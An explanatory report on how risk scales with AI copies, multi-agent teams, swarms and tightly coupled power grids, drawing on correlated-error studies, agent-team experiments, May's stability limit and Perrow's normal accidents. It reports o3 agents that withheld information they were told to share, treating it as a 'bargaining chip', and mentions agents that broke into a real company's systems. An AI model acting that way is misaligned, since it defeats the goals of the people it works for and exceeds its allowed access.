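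*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how little extra copies can add. It had several language models answer forecasting questions repeatedly and found a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of copies of the same model, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 would mean identical errors. A standard formula converts a correlation *r* among *N* forecasters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

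*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

Ten copies of an AI model with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and even a million copies would be equivalent to only about 1.5. In a simulated market, ten copies trading together were right 67.6% of the time and one copy working alone was right 70.2% of the time, but this difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the figures.

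Buying models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because the models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with more choices per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Better models make fewer mistakes, but other good models may share a larger proportion of them.

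These comparisons probably overstate how much the models share a flaw. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two unrelated students would agree more often than chance. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that excess agreement can change drastically with the definition of independence and the choice of models and questions. But *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites studies that calculated a separate chance level for each pair of models and still found more agreement than chance would predict.

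*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions that had since been settled. If an event had a 10% chance and then happened, three perfect forecasters would all appear wrong in the same direction. Some of the correlation is therefore due to chance and would remain whichever models were chosen, and the same is true of the simulated market.

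Shared errors matter most when one model checks another. If a model makes a mistake once in 100 answers and an independent checker misses one mistake in 100, an error gets past both once in 10,000 answers. If the checker would make half of the same mistakes itself, and so misses them, an error gets through about once in 200 answers. Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they used one model to grade others. The grader overrated models that were less accurate than it was, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

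Consolidation creates the same exposure on a larger scale. Maven has replaced several older systems, so a single flaw can now affect all its users, although a single correction can also reach them all. An organisation that keeps a second model as a safeguard could run both models on its own past emergencies and count how often they fail together. That would be a better test of the safeguard than checking whether the models come from different suppliers.

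## How interactions multiply as components and agents are added

Copies of one model can fail together even if they exchange no messages. When components also affect one another, a failure may occur only when two or more of them act in combination, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of components.

### Counting the combinations

Among *n* components there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 groups of three:

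| Components | Pairs | Groups of three | Groups of any size from two up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,013 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

A network of 100 devices has 110 times as many possible pairs as a network of 10, and nearly 1,350 times as many possible groups of three. Connecting one more device to the network of 100 adds 100 pairs and 4,950 groups of three.

If one pair of components in 1,000 has a harmful interaction that nobody has noticed, a network of 10 components would probably contain no such pair (the expected number is 0.045), but a network of 100 would contain about five. This is the simplest argument for expecting the number of surprises to grow faster than the number of components.

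The argument assumes that every component can affect every other. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, note that the formula for pairs counts possible relationships among agents, not the messages they send. If each component affects only four neighbours, 10 components have 20 connected pairs and 100 have 200, so the number of harmful pairs grows only in proportion to the number of components.

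A central controller reduces the connections further, because 100 devices that communicate only with the controller have 100 links. But the controller can pass one device's mistake on to all the others, so a system with few direct links may still have many indirect ones.

### How many conditions a fault needs

Interactions among large groups of components matter only if some faults need many conditions to coincide. Richard Kuhn and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, studied how many conditions it took to trigger failures in conventional software, including medical device software and a web browser. They found that one or two conditions, such as a particular setting and a particular input, were enough to trigger most failures, and very few failures needed more than a handful.

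This makes testing easier than the totals above suggest, because a single test tries many pairs at once. Ten on/off settings have 1,024 possible arrangements, but six well-chosen tests cover all four on/off combinations of every pair. With 100 settings, ten tests are enough. Those tests would trigger every fault that depends on only two settings, but could easily miss one that depends on five.

AI agents are harder to test in this way because they have no fixed list of settings. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) explain in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that, unlike older software, an agent can respond differently to the same message, so two agents that worked well together in a test may fail the next day. Agents also exchange messages in ordinary language, so no tester could list every possible message, and the meaning can drift as agents pass messages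 on, without an obvious error at any step. For example, one agent might report that a transformer is running warm, a second might summarise this as overheating, and a third might arrange to shut the transformer down.

The NIST findings therefore apply better to a network of ordinary controllers than to a team of agents. The best evidence on agents comes from experiments that vary their number or how they work together.

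### Small teams under controlled conditions

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. (This is a different team from the Kim and colleagues who studied correlated errors.) They used nine models from three companies, or eight on two of the task sets, which gave 260 configurations. Every configuration had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so the members of a team had to share what a single agent had to itself. There were four kinds of team:

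- Independent: the agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- Centralised: a coordinating agent hands out the work and checks the results.
- Decentralised: the agents debate their findings until they agree.
- Hybrid: a coordinator directs the agents, who can also message one another.

The study's best-known result is that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the text the agents produced, of how much extra work their coordination failures caused, not of how many more answers were wrong. Kim and colleagues put the increase in failed tasks at a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. Averaged over all six task sets, single agents failed 53% of the tasks, independent teams 63% and centralised teams 54%.

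The larger figures are also hard to interpret, because independent agents score worst on a measure of coordination failure even though they do not coordinate at all. After the researchers controlled for other features of the teams, such as their efficiency, error amplification on its own did not help to predict success. Central checking plausibly stops some errors from spreading, but a factor of 17 greatly overstates the difference a user would notice.

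The type of task mattered much more than whether agents worked in a team. In financial analysis, centralised teams succeeded 63% of the time and single agents 35%, because several agents could study company filings and news in parallel. In Minecraft planning, single agents succeeded 57% of the time and independent teams only 17%. A typical Minecraft job was to look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object. The teams split these steps among several agents, which used up their budget exchanging information that a single agent could have observed directly. Averaged over all the tasks and kinds of team, using a team had almost no effect.

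A control room might benefit from having several agents check the weather, expected demand and maintenance records in parallel. A single agent would probably be better at drafting a switching plan, where each step depends on the one before.

Using a team also changed the kinds of error. Teams had coordination failures that a lone agent cannot have, such as misreading another agent's message or claiming a job that another agent has already started. These occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams, 3.2% in decentralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules. But single agents left out information they had already established at rates of 16% to 25%, and a coordinator reduced this to about 8%.

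Kim and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to all 260 configurations and found no clear effect of the number of agents. If the number made no difference, chance would produce an apparent effect at least this large about half the time. But the teams had at most four agents, so the analysis could show little about large teams. There was some evidence that extra agents help when a single agent usually fails and do harm when it succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This pattern became less certain when the researchers allowed for having only six sets of tasks.

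The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. In a curve fitted to the results, doubling the agents roughly triples the turns. The curve predicts 157 turns for ten agents, compared with about 7 for one, but ten agents is well beyond the team sizes used to fit it. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, teams built on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

### Teams of up to a hundred

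Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied much larger teams in *SILO-BENCH*, dividing the data for each task among the agents so that none could work out the answer alone. In the simplest tasks, such as finding the largest number, one agent can collect a partial result from each of the others. In tasks of medium difficulty, such as calculating running totals, agents mainly need information from their neighbours. In the hardest tasks, such as sorting a long list, any agent may need data from any other.

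Liu and colleagues tested teams of 2 to 100 agents on 30 tasks, using three methods of communication and three models, for a total of 1,620 runs. They scored each team by the share of its agents that gave the right answer. They also gave all the data to a single agent and calculated how far the team fell short, as a percentage of the single agent's success rate. If the single agent succeeded 80% of the time and the team scored 41%, the loss was 49%.

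With two agents, this loss ranged from 15% on the simplest tasks to 49% on the hardest. With fifty, it was 46% on the simplest tasks, 80% on the middle group and 100% on the hardest. These figures are for GPT-OSS-120B, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download. On the hardest tasks its results were:

| Agents | Success of one agent with all the data | Success of the team | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
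| 2 | 80% | 41% | 49% |
| 10 | 60% | 9% | 85% |
| 50 | 27% | 0% | 100% |
| 100 | 10% | 0% | 100% |

The single agent also did worse in the rows with more agents, because each extra agent came with extra data. The gap between the single agent and the team was widest at five and ten agents, at about 51 percentage points, and shrank to 27 points at fifty. A loss of 100% therefore means that the team never succeeded at something a single agent did only about a quarter of the time. On the middle group of tasks, the share lost fell from 80% to 62% between fifty and a hundred agents, so coordination losses do not rise steadily with team size.

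They also depend on how much the agents need from one another. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models, solved none of the hardest tasks with fifty or more agents. On the simplest tasks, it scored 41% with a hundred agents, down from 85% with two.

As teams grew, the agents used a smaller share of the possible connections. In a typical run, two DeepSeek agents sent each other about six messages, and a hundred agents sent about 1,400 in total. The number of pairs rose from one to 4,950, so most pairs in the large team never communicated directly. The formula for pairs therefore greatly overstates how many interactions took place. The missing interactions could also be a problem, because the hardest tasks required information from every agent.

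Liu and colleagues used the logs to classify what went wrong, and some runs had more than one problem. In 37% of the classified runs, some agents submitted an answer too early. One agent in a team of 100 had heard from only 28 others when it answered 208, and the right answer was 114. In 30%, the agents disagreed. One team of 100 gave 12 different values for the same checksum. In 29%, an agent had received all the data but still miscalculated, sometimes by only one. All of the models tested are now well behind the leading ones, so newer agents may do better in teams of the same size.

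### Doubling a team

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) studied whether agents help each other when they lose nothing by helping. They simulated a company in which ten agents hold different pieces of information. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces. The agents can see who holds what, and can request or send as many pieces as they like. Their instructions are to maximise the company's total revenue.

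A simple program that always asked, shared and submitted immediately completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds, which serves as the maximum. Teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents completed 161, and teams of OpenAI's o3 agents completed 34.

Yadav and colleagues then doubled the team to 20 agents. The maximum rose to about 400, because each agent adds its own tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's total rose to 293, but its share of the maximum fell from 79% to 73%. The share fell for six of the eight models, most of all for DeepSeek-R1, which dropped from 41% to 20%, though its results varied widely between runs. The other two models, o3 and GPT-4.1-mini, gained about one percentage point each but did badly at both sizes.

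The paper also describes a collapse in efficiency with 20 agents, but this seems to come from a change in how efficiency was measured. With ten agents, efficiency is the share of ready tasks that they submitted. With 20, it equals the number of completed tasks divided by 400. The figures for how often agents answered requests are also doubtful, because the rate with 20 agents is 85% of the rate with ten for every model and for the simple program. The task totals show no such pattern, so they are more reliable. They suggest a moderate loss for most models.

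### Why the results differ

The three experiments seem to disagree about whether the number of agents matters, but each of them changed something else along with it:

| Experiment | Number of agents | What else changed as the team grew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 1 to 4 | Each agent had a smaller share of a fixed budget | No clear effect overall |
| Yadav and colleagues | 10 and 20 | There were more tasks to complete | Most teams fell further below the maximum |
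| Liu and colleagues | 2 to 100 | There were more data to combine | Heavy losses when agents needed data from the whole team |

These results are compatible. Four agents form only six pairs, so coordination can take little effort, and whether a team helps depends on the kind of task. Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs, so if the job requires information from every agent, there are many more chances for a message to go missing. In the simulated company, the agents also depended on each other, but each task needed only four pieces of information however large the team was. Most of the larger teams there completed more tasks in total but fewer per agent.

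A description of the agents' work is therefore more useful to an operator than the number of agents. Fifty agents that each monitor one substation and report to a coordinator are likely to behave very differently from fifty that must agree on a plan to restore power.

When Wu and colleagues varied the number of agents from 1 to 32, each agent processed the least text in groups of around eight, while the total continued to rise. This part of their study measured how much text the agents processed, so it does not show that eight agents make the fewest mistakes.

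It is also difficult to separate the effects of coordination from those of access to information. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe a recent argument that many comparisons give the team more tools or longer documents than the single agent, so nobody can tell what caused the difference. They tried to avoid this by using one model, with the same tools and instructions, to forecast the outcomes of 100 events under five forms of organisation. No difference between any two forms remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons, though 100 events may have been too few to detect a modest effect.

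### Poor performance and surprise

Most of these results concern how often teams fail. Frequent failure is a reason not to use a team, but it can be predictable. An engineer who had read Liu and colleagues' results, for example, would expect fifty GPT-OSS agents to fail at sorting a list.

Kim and colleagues came closest to measuring predictability. Their statistical model picked the best form of organisation in 87% of the configurations they had held back, compared with 20% for guessing. It was much worse at predicting the success rate itself, explaining only about 37% of the variation. An engineer could perhaps use such a model to choose between two designs, but would still have to test the chosen one to learn how reliable it is.

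Some of the behaviour in these experiments was unplanned. In one of Liu and colleagues' simplest tasks, the agents sent nearly all their messages to a single agent, which collected the results although nobody had assigned it that role. This fits the definition of emergent behaviour, but an expert might well have predicted it, because it was close to the best arrangement in theory. However, on the hardest tasks, such leaders received more data than they could handle and made results worse, which the researchers found counterintuitive.

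o3's behaviour in the simulated company was stranger. Yadav and colleagues tested its skills separately by having a program do one side of the exchange. Teams of o3 agents reached 95% of the maximum when the program answered every request, but 15% when it made all the requests and the agents had only to share and submit. The agents were evidently able to do the work but often did not share what they had.

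Their private notes contained talk of withholding or bargaining in 39% of cases, and one called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The simulation had no market, and agents gained nothing by withholding information. A model's notes may not reveal why it acted as it did, but a small payment for sharing nearly tripled the teams' output, which suggests that reluctance to share was at least part of the problem. The notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such talk.

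A test of one agent alone could not have revealed this, because the agent would have had nobody to withhold information from. To that extent, interaction creates new opportunities for unexpected behaviour. But the behaviour appeared with ten agents and depended heavily on the model. The experiment does not show that it becomes more common in larger teams.

Counts of the kinds of failure are only limited evidence of how failures grow as agents are added. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov report that an earlier study by Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures in more than 1,600 multi-agent runs into 14 kinds. Agents can be combined in far more than 14 ways, which suggests that many combinations fail in similar ways. But the number of kinds depends on how finely researchers sort the failures. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) collected more than 60 named types of failure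 from 27 papers on AI agents, then merged them into six groups. Only two of those papers were mainly about coordination between agents.

To find out whether surprises multiply as agents are added, researchers would have to write down what they expect from teams of, say, 5, 20 and 100 agents, then count the behaviours nobody had listed. None of these studies did so. The largest team they studied had 100 agents. The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into a real company's systems involved about 1,200.

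### Swarms that are reliable as a whole

Interaction can also make a system more dependable. Trusilo argued in the Lieber Institute's series on military AI that the drones in a swarm may become harder to predict individually while the swarm as a whole becomes more reliable. He offered no measurements, but a simple calculation shows how this could happen.

Suppose ten drones must search ten areas, and each drone has a 10% chance of breaking down on the way. If every drone has one fixed area, the operator knows where each will go. But all ten areas get searched only if no drone breaks down, and the chance of that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

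Now suppose the drones can take over from each other, and each has enough fuel to search two areas. The swarm succeeds if at least five drones survive, which has a probability of more than 99.9%. The search is now far more reliable, although the operator can no longer predict which areas a particular drone will visit, because that depends on which of the others break down.

Trusilo gives the example of the Hunter 2-S, a swarming drone made by Halcon. He expects such a swarm to use its drones in new ways in a real conflict, which he thinks would make it harder to defend against. Critics may object that nobody can explain what each drone will do, while supporters may reply that the swarm achieves its objective more reliably. He considers both positions valid, depending on whether one judges the individual drone or the swarm.

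For armed drones, this choice is critical. A commander who cares only about completing the search can accept not knowing which drone goes where, but someone responsible for protecting civilians has to consider every drone and every strike, because a 99.9% chance of completing the mission is no evidence about whether the people below are safe.

The calculation also assumes that the drones break down independently and can always communicate. If there is a 5% chance that an enemy jams their radio links, limiting each drone to its original area, the swarm's chance of success falls to about 97%, still much better than 35%. But jamming is now a common cause of failure, whereas it barely mattered when the areas were fixed. Two drones might also each conclude that the other had taken over an area, a kind of coordination failure that Kim and colleagues saw only in teams.

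A well-designed swarm could therefore fail less often than separate drones but in more ways. The benefit also depends on spare capacity, in this case the fuel to search a second area. When a line on a power grid fails, the remaining lines automatically pick up its load, and they may fail too if they have no spare capacity.

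## How tight coupling turns small faults into large failures

A power grid whose lines have little spare capacity is tightly coupled, so one failed line can overload a second and then a third. This is a cascade, a sequence in which each failure helps cause the next. Researchers have long asked whether larger systems are more likely to be unstable, and the best-known mathematical answer comes from ecology.

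### A limit on random systems

In 1972 Robert May challenged ecologists' assumption that complicated ecosystems are more stable than simple ones. They had assumed this partly because energy can reach each species by more routes in a complicated ecosystem. May used a calculation that applies to any large system of interacting parts. It tests whether the system is stable, meaning that a small disturbance dies away instead of growing.

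May's system has *S* parts. Left alone, each part returns to its normal state at a rate of 1, which is its self-damping. Any part directly affects any other with probability *C*. The strength of each effect is a random number, as likely to be positive as negative, with a typical size σ. If *S* is large, the system is almost certainly stable when

σ√(*SC*) < 1

and almost certainly unstable when the left side is greater than 1.

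*SC* is roughly the number of other parts that act on each part. Some push the part up and others push it down, so their effects partly cancel, and the combined push grows only with the square root of their number. The system is stable as long as the damping is stronger than this push. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) generalises this condition to σ√(*SC*) < *d* for self-damping of any strength *d*. The proof uses eigenvalues, which measure how fast each pattern of disturbance grows or shrinks. In a large random system, the eigenvalues fill a disk of radius σ√(*SC*) centred on −*d*, and if the disk extends past zero, some patterns grow.

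With *d* = 1, the limit on σ changes as follows:

| Parts | Chance that one part affects another | Effects on each part | Highest stable σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | about 10 | 0.32 |
| 400 | 0.1 | about 40 | 0.16 |
| 400 | 0.025 | about 10 | 0.32 |

Quadrupling the number of parts halves the interaction strength the system can tolerate, but only if each part also has four times as many links. If the number of links per part stays the same, as in the last row, the limit doesn't fall.

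The arrangement of the links matters too. May compared random systems of 12 parts with systems that had the same average number of links, all within three separate groups of four. Almost none of the ungrouped systems were stable, compared with 35% of the grouped ones.

Recovery slows as a system approaches the limit. At σ√(*SC*) = 0.9, the slowest pattern of disturbance takes about ten times as long to fade as a disturbance in a single part. An operator who tracked recovery times could therefore get some warning before adding the last few links.

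### Where engineered systems differ

*Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) treats May's system as a null model, a baseline for what to expect if the interactions follow no pattern. May wanted ecologists to look for the "devious strategies of nature" that keep real ecosystems stable. Large real systems generally seem to be stable, and *Dynamic stability of complex networks* (2020) attributes this to non-random patterns that develop as a network's layout and behaviour affect each other.

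Engineers create such patterns on purpose. A heater warms a room, and the warmth makes the thermostat turn the heater down, so the two effects have opposite signs. Predators and prey affect each other in a similar way. Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, found that these opposed pairs make a system more stable, while pairs that both help or both harm each other make it less stable. If ρ is the correlation between the two effects in a pair, the limit becomes

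σ√(*SC*)(1 + ρ) < *d*.

With ρ = −0.5, the system of 100 parts in the table could tolerate interactions of up to 0.63 instead of 0.32. Allesina and Tang showed that predator-prey networks can be arbitrarily large and still stable if the pairs are tightly coupled. Tight coupling helps here because every effect produces a response that counteracts it. It would destabilise two trading programs that each buy because the other has bought.

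Real components also differ in their damping. Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, deals with this by using a method from control engineering instead of random numbers. The engineer looks for a quantity, comparable to the energy of a swinging pendulum, that always falls after a disturbance. If there is one, the system must settle. In the simplest version, the only thing that counts against stability is the imbalance within each pair of effects. If one component pushes another with a strength of +5 and the other pushes back with −5, they merely pass the disturbance back and forth while damping removes it. If the return push is −3, the imbalance is half the sum, or 1, and the pair is certain to settle if each component's damping is above 1. (It may settle with less, because this version is cautious.)

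Thorne's method can test a particular design and give a minimum speed of recovery. For someone who runs a network, this is more useful than knowing what most random networks would do. The method also changes the question from whether larger systems become unstable to which structures keep them stable as they grow.

May's limit has a more serious weakness when applied to power grids, because it covers only small disturbances, whose effects are proportional to their causes. A circuit breaker does nothing until the current reaches a set level, then disconnects the line completely. A grid could therefore recover from every small disturbance and still collapse after a larger one.

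### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents deals with this kind of collapse, though without equations. He expected the worst trouble where hidden interactions combine with tight coupling. *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia article on the theory, lists signs of both. Hidden interactions are likely where parts sit close together, share connections, feed back on each other and can be observed only indirectly. Coupling is tight where nobody can delay a process or reorder its steps, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff.

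He developed the theory from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four things failed, one of them a newly installed safety device. The other three failures had all happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four alone. Together, they produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

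Perrow's two features, tight coupling and unexpected interactions, can occur separately. A dam is tightly coupled, but its failures are easy to understand. A university has many unexpected interactions but is loosely coupled, because staff can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

Systems with both tight coupling and hidden interactions are hard to manage. Tight coupling requires central control, because events move fast and only the top level can see the whole system. But when interactions are hidden, the people closest to a fault are the most likely to understand it, so they need local control. Perrow saw no clear solution except an extensive redesign that would make the system less efficient.

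Growth does not always make this worse. Jet engines have fewer hidden interactions than the piston engines they replaced, and air traffic control became less tightly coupled once controllers could keep aircraft in separate, narrow routes. Many computers failed at the start of 2000 because of the way they stored dates, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow took this as a sign that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought, although extensive repairs beforehand had also helped. He also concluded that several of the best-known disasters of the 1980s, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, were not normal accidents, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes.

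### The reply from high-reliability research

Other researchers study what they call high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous systems with very few accidents. They emphasise training, learning from experience and making safety a goal at every level. *Perceptions of Process Safety* (Cowley, Denyer and Kutsch, 2019) reports that many writers think safety in oil, gas and chemical plants comes from people's ability to make sense of the unexpected and improvise, as well as from engineering and rules. On this view, a good crew could stop a combination of failures that no designer foresaw.

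Scott Sagan compared the two theories using accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system. According to Perrow, who is not a neutral source, Sagan found that high-reliability theory explained them less well. Organisations often failed to learn from accidents, and they put production pressure and the interests of particular groups ahead of safety. Sagan also argued that backup equipment may do more harm than good. The safety device at Three Mile Island is a possible example, since it was one of the four things that failed.

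The dispute is hard to settle from accident records. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that a system with no normal accidents so far could still have one tomorrow, so a clean record cannot refute Perrow. His opponents' view is similarly hard to refute, because after any accident they can say that the organisation was not reliable enough.

### Tests on refineries and software

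Comparing many plants is more informative than studying the record of one, but it requires a measure of complexity, which Perrow did not supply. Frederick Wolf tried to provide one for oil refineries. In *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), he noted that the theory had rarely been tested since Perrow's book came out in 1984.

*Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) describes how Wolf estimated the largest number of different states a refinery could be in. Wolf counted each refinery's processing units, the pipes between them, and the points where pipes meet or staff monitor and control the flow. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material and more fires and explosions.

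This supports Perrow's theory, but bigger refineries also tend to have more units and pipes, and more places that can leak. Accident totals could therefore rise with complexity even if failures never interacted. A stricter test would compare refineries of similar size, or count only accidents in which several failures combined. Sammarco adds that the index works only for refineries.

Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a relationship between the resources available to a refinery and how often it accidentally released hazardous substances. If there were no real connection, chance would produce a result this strong in only about 1 in 100 studies. Wolf suggested that managers may tighten coupling through budget decisions, even when the process doesn't require it. A power company could also tighten coupling by cutting its repair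 crews, without adding any components to its grid.

Sammarco had 32 people operate a simpler and a more complex version of a simulated lighting control system, with half starting on each. They rated the more complex version as less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use. He also calculated 15 measures of complexity from a map of which variables depended on which, and five were related to these ratings. The experiment is good evidence that complexity makes a system harder for its users to predict. But it covered only one small system and recorded people's impressions, so it cannot show how many more accidents would follow.

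### Fewer blackouts, but larger ones

Nobody can build the same power grid in several sizes to see which one fails most, so researchers use simulations. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2014), in *Does size matter?*, used a model called OPA, in which each simulated day has the following steps:

1. Demand grows by 0.005% and fluctuates at random.
2. A few lines fail by chance.
3. The program adjusts the output of the power stations to serve as much demand as it can over the remaining lines.
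4. Any line that was overloaded during this adjustment fails with a fixed probability. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until no more lines fail.
5. The demand left without power is the size of the blackout. The lines involved then get more capacity.

They compared a connected network of 1,600 nodes, the points where lines meet, with 16 separate networks of 100 nodes each, and did the same for smaller totals. The connected networks had fewer blackouts because a surplus in one place could cover a shortage in another. The average blackout cut off about the same share of demand in both cases, but very large blackouts made up more of the total in the connected networks. The separate networks had more medium-sized blackouts and far fewer very large ones.

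To compare the two, Carreras and colleagues assumed that the cost of a blackout is proportional to the power lost multiplied by its duration, and that larger blackouts last proportionately longer. A blackout ten times as large therefore costs 100 times as much. In the main comparison, the connected networks had fewer blackouts and the average one was no larger, so their total cost would have been lower if cost had been proportional to the power lost alone.

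With the squared cost, there was a size at which connection brought the greatest benefit relative to separate networks. It depended on how likely an overloaded line was to fail:

| Chance that an overloaded line fails | Best size, in nodes |
|---|---|
| 7.5% | 230 |
| 3.7% | 332 |
| 2.8% | 449 |
| 1.8% | 656 |
| 0.9% | 1,895 |

The last figure is an extrapolation, since the largest simulated network had 1,600 nodes. Connected networks larger than the best size still carry less risk than separate ones, up to a point. With a 3.7% chance of failure, the best size was 332 nodes and that point was about 1,000.

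The Nextgov article *How the U.S. Power Grid Is Like a Big Pile of Sand* gave a single range instead, quoting Newman as saying that the best size was 500 to 700 nodes. It described the study as an analysis of the western US grid, which has more than 16,000 nodes. The range does not appear in the paper, and it corresponds to a failure probability of roughly 2%, only one of the values that Carreras and colleagues considered. Their networks were also artificial. The study mentions the western grid because researchers had earlier checked OPA against its data, using models of the grid with different numbers of nodes. The node count therefore depends partly on how much detail a modeller includes, so the range does not show that the western grid should be split into about 25 pieces.

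The table is still useful for judging automation because the best grid size is roughly inversely proportional to the chance that an overloaded line fails. If AI halved that chance, for example by rerouting power sooner, the best size would roughly double. A larger grid is therefore not necessarily more dangerous if its components become more reliable as it grows.

### How much to connect two grids

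*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) uses a sandpile model to study how many links two neighbouring grids should have between them. Grains of sand, which represent load, land on nodes at random. When a node has as many grains as it has links, it topples and passes one grain along each link, which may make its neighbours topple too.

Researchers simulated two networks of 2,000 nodes and varied the chance that a node was linked to the other network. As this rose from 0.1% to about 7.5%, the chance that a cascade would topple more than half of one network fell by 70%, because the other network absorbed the extra load. With more links than that, the chance rose again, because load could return more easily and each network suffered more cascades that had started in the other.

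The best number of links between two networks depends on whether the goal is to protect one of them or both. The links that protected each network from its largest cascades made the largest cascades across both networks slightly bigger. Most of this increase came from the extra load that the new links allowed the system to carry, and it largely disappeared when existing links were moved instead of new ones being added. The best number also differed between networks with unequal capacity. In one simulation, the weaker network did best when about 5% of nodes had a link to the other network, and the stronger one when about 30% did.

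Brummitt and colleagues also ran the model on the layouts of two real grids in the south-eastern United States, which have 439 and 504 nodes and eight links between them. In the model, adding eight more links between the grids made the largest cascades within one grid smaller. This is weak evidence for building the links, because the model treats electrical load like toppling sand, which doesn't follow the laws that govern electric current.

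### Sudden collapse in larger grids

In the sandpile model, a failing node affects only its immediate neighbours. But when one line fails in a real grid, the flow changes on lines far away, so counting direct links understates how much the parts affect each other. *The equal load-sharing model of cascade failures in power grids* (Scala and De Sanctis Lucentini, 2015) describes the opposite extreme, in which the load of a failed line spreads equally over all the lines that still work.

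Such a system can collapse suddenly. Suppose, for example, that ten lines share a load of 800 units. Seven can carry 105 units each, and the other three can carry 79, 85 and 95.

| Lines working | Load on each | What fails next | Cut in demand that would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | the line with capacity 79 | 10 |
| 9 | 88.9 | the line with capacity 85 | 35 |
| 8 | 100 | the line with capacity 95 | 40 |
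| 7 | 114.3 | all seven | 65 |

With a total load of 780, each line would carry 78 units and none would fail. An increase of less than 3% would be enough to make the whole grid collapse.

When Scala and De Sanctis Lucentini let the initial loads vary at random, the point of collapse varied too. Over some range of average load, a grid might survive or fail depending on how the load was spread. This range narrowed with the square root of the number of lines, so it was half as wide for a grid with four times as many lines. The larger grid is in one sense more predictable, because an operator who knows its limit can rely on it, but it is also more likely to surprise an operator who expects a gradual decline as a warning.

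They also found that larger test grids had a greater share of lines that were weak compared with their strongest ones, and in the model this made the collapse bigger and brought it on at a lower load. They suggested that joining national grids could have the same effect, since it often means adding a few very strong lines. However, their model exaggerates the danger because it doesn't let the load fall as customers lose power or let the grid split into islands that keep working separately, both of which can happen in real grids.

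### How well the models match real blackouts

Records of real blackouts contain more very large events than one would expect if failures were independent. The models reproduce this pattern, and OPA approximately matches the distribution of blackout sizes in western North America.

That match gives only limited support to conclusions about grid size. Records from the western grid show how one large network behaves, but there are no records from 16 separate western grids to compare them with. The sandpile model also produces occasional very large cascades, although it does not represent electricity, so a model can produce a realistic spread of cascade sizes without having the right mechanism. Scala and De Sanctis Lucentini cite an analysis of blackouts in several countries which suggests that other causes may matter more than a grid's tendency to drift towards its limits.

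The models most consistently show that connections help a grid cope with ordinary shortages but can also spread failures further. They are much less reliable as a guide to the right number of nodes or links. Results from OPA suggest that a growing grid could have fewer failures per year even as its worst year becomes more severe.

### Fast decisions that tighten or loosen coupling

Power grids were tightly coupled before anyone added AI to them. In Europe, operators plan generation a day ahead and adjust it every 15 minutes, but electrical disturbances spread far faster. The equipment that responds in time is mostly automatic protection. It disconnects an overloaded line to prevent damage, but this shifts the load to other lines and can widen a cascade of failures.

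A fast controller could loosen the coupling by shedding load early, which means briefly disconnecting some customers to protect the rest. In the ten-line example, it would need to cut 10 units if it acted before the first failure, but 65 if it waited until three lines had failed. No person could make that decision in time, which is a strong argument for automating it.

But several controllers may respond to the same fault. Suppose three utilities run the same program, and each cuts 35 units after the first line fails. Together they disconnect 105, three times as much as necessary. If all three then detect spare capacity and reconnect their customers at the same time, the load returns to 800 and the second line fails after all.

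May's formula roughly separates helpful controllers from harmful ones, at least for small disturbances. A controller that returns its own equipment to normal adds self-damping, and doubling *d* doubles the interaction strength the system can tolerate. A controller that reacts to other controllers adds links or strengthens them, which moves the system closer to that limit. The household charging programs that all respond to one electricity price are of this second kind, even though each controls only one car.

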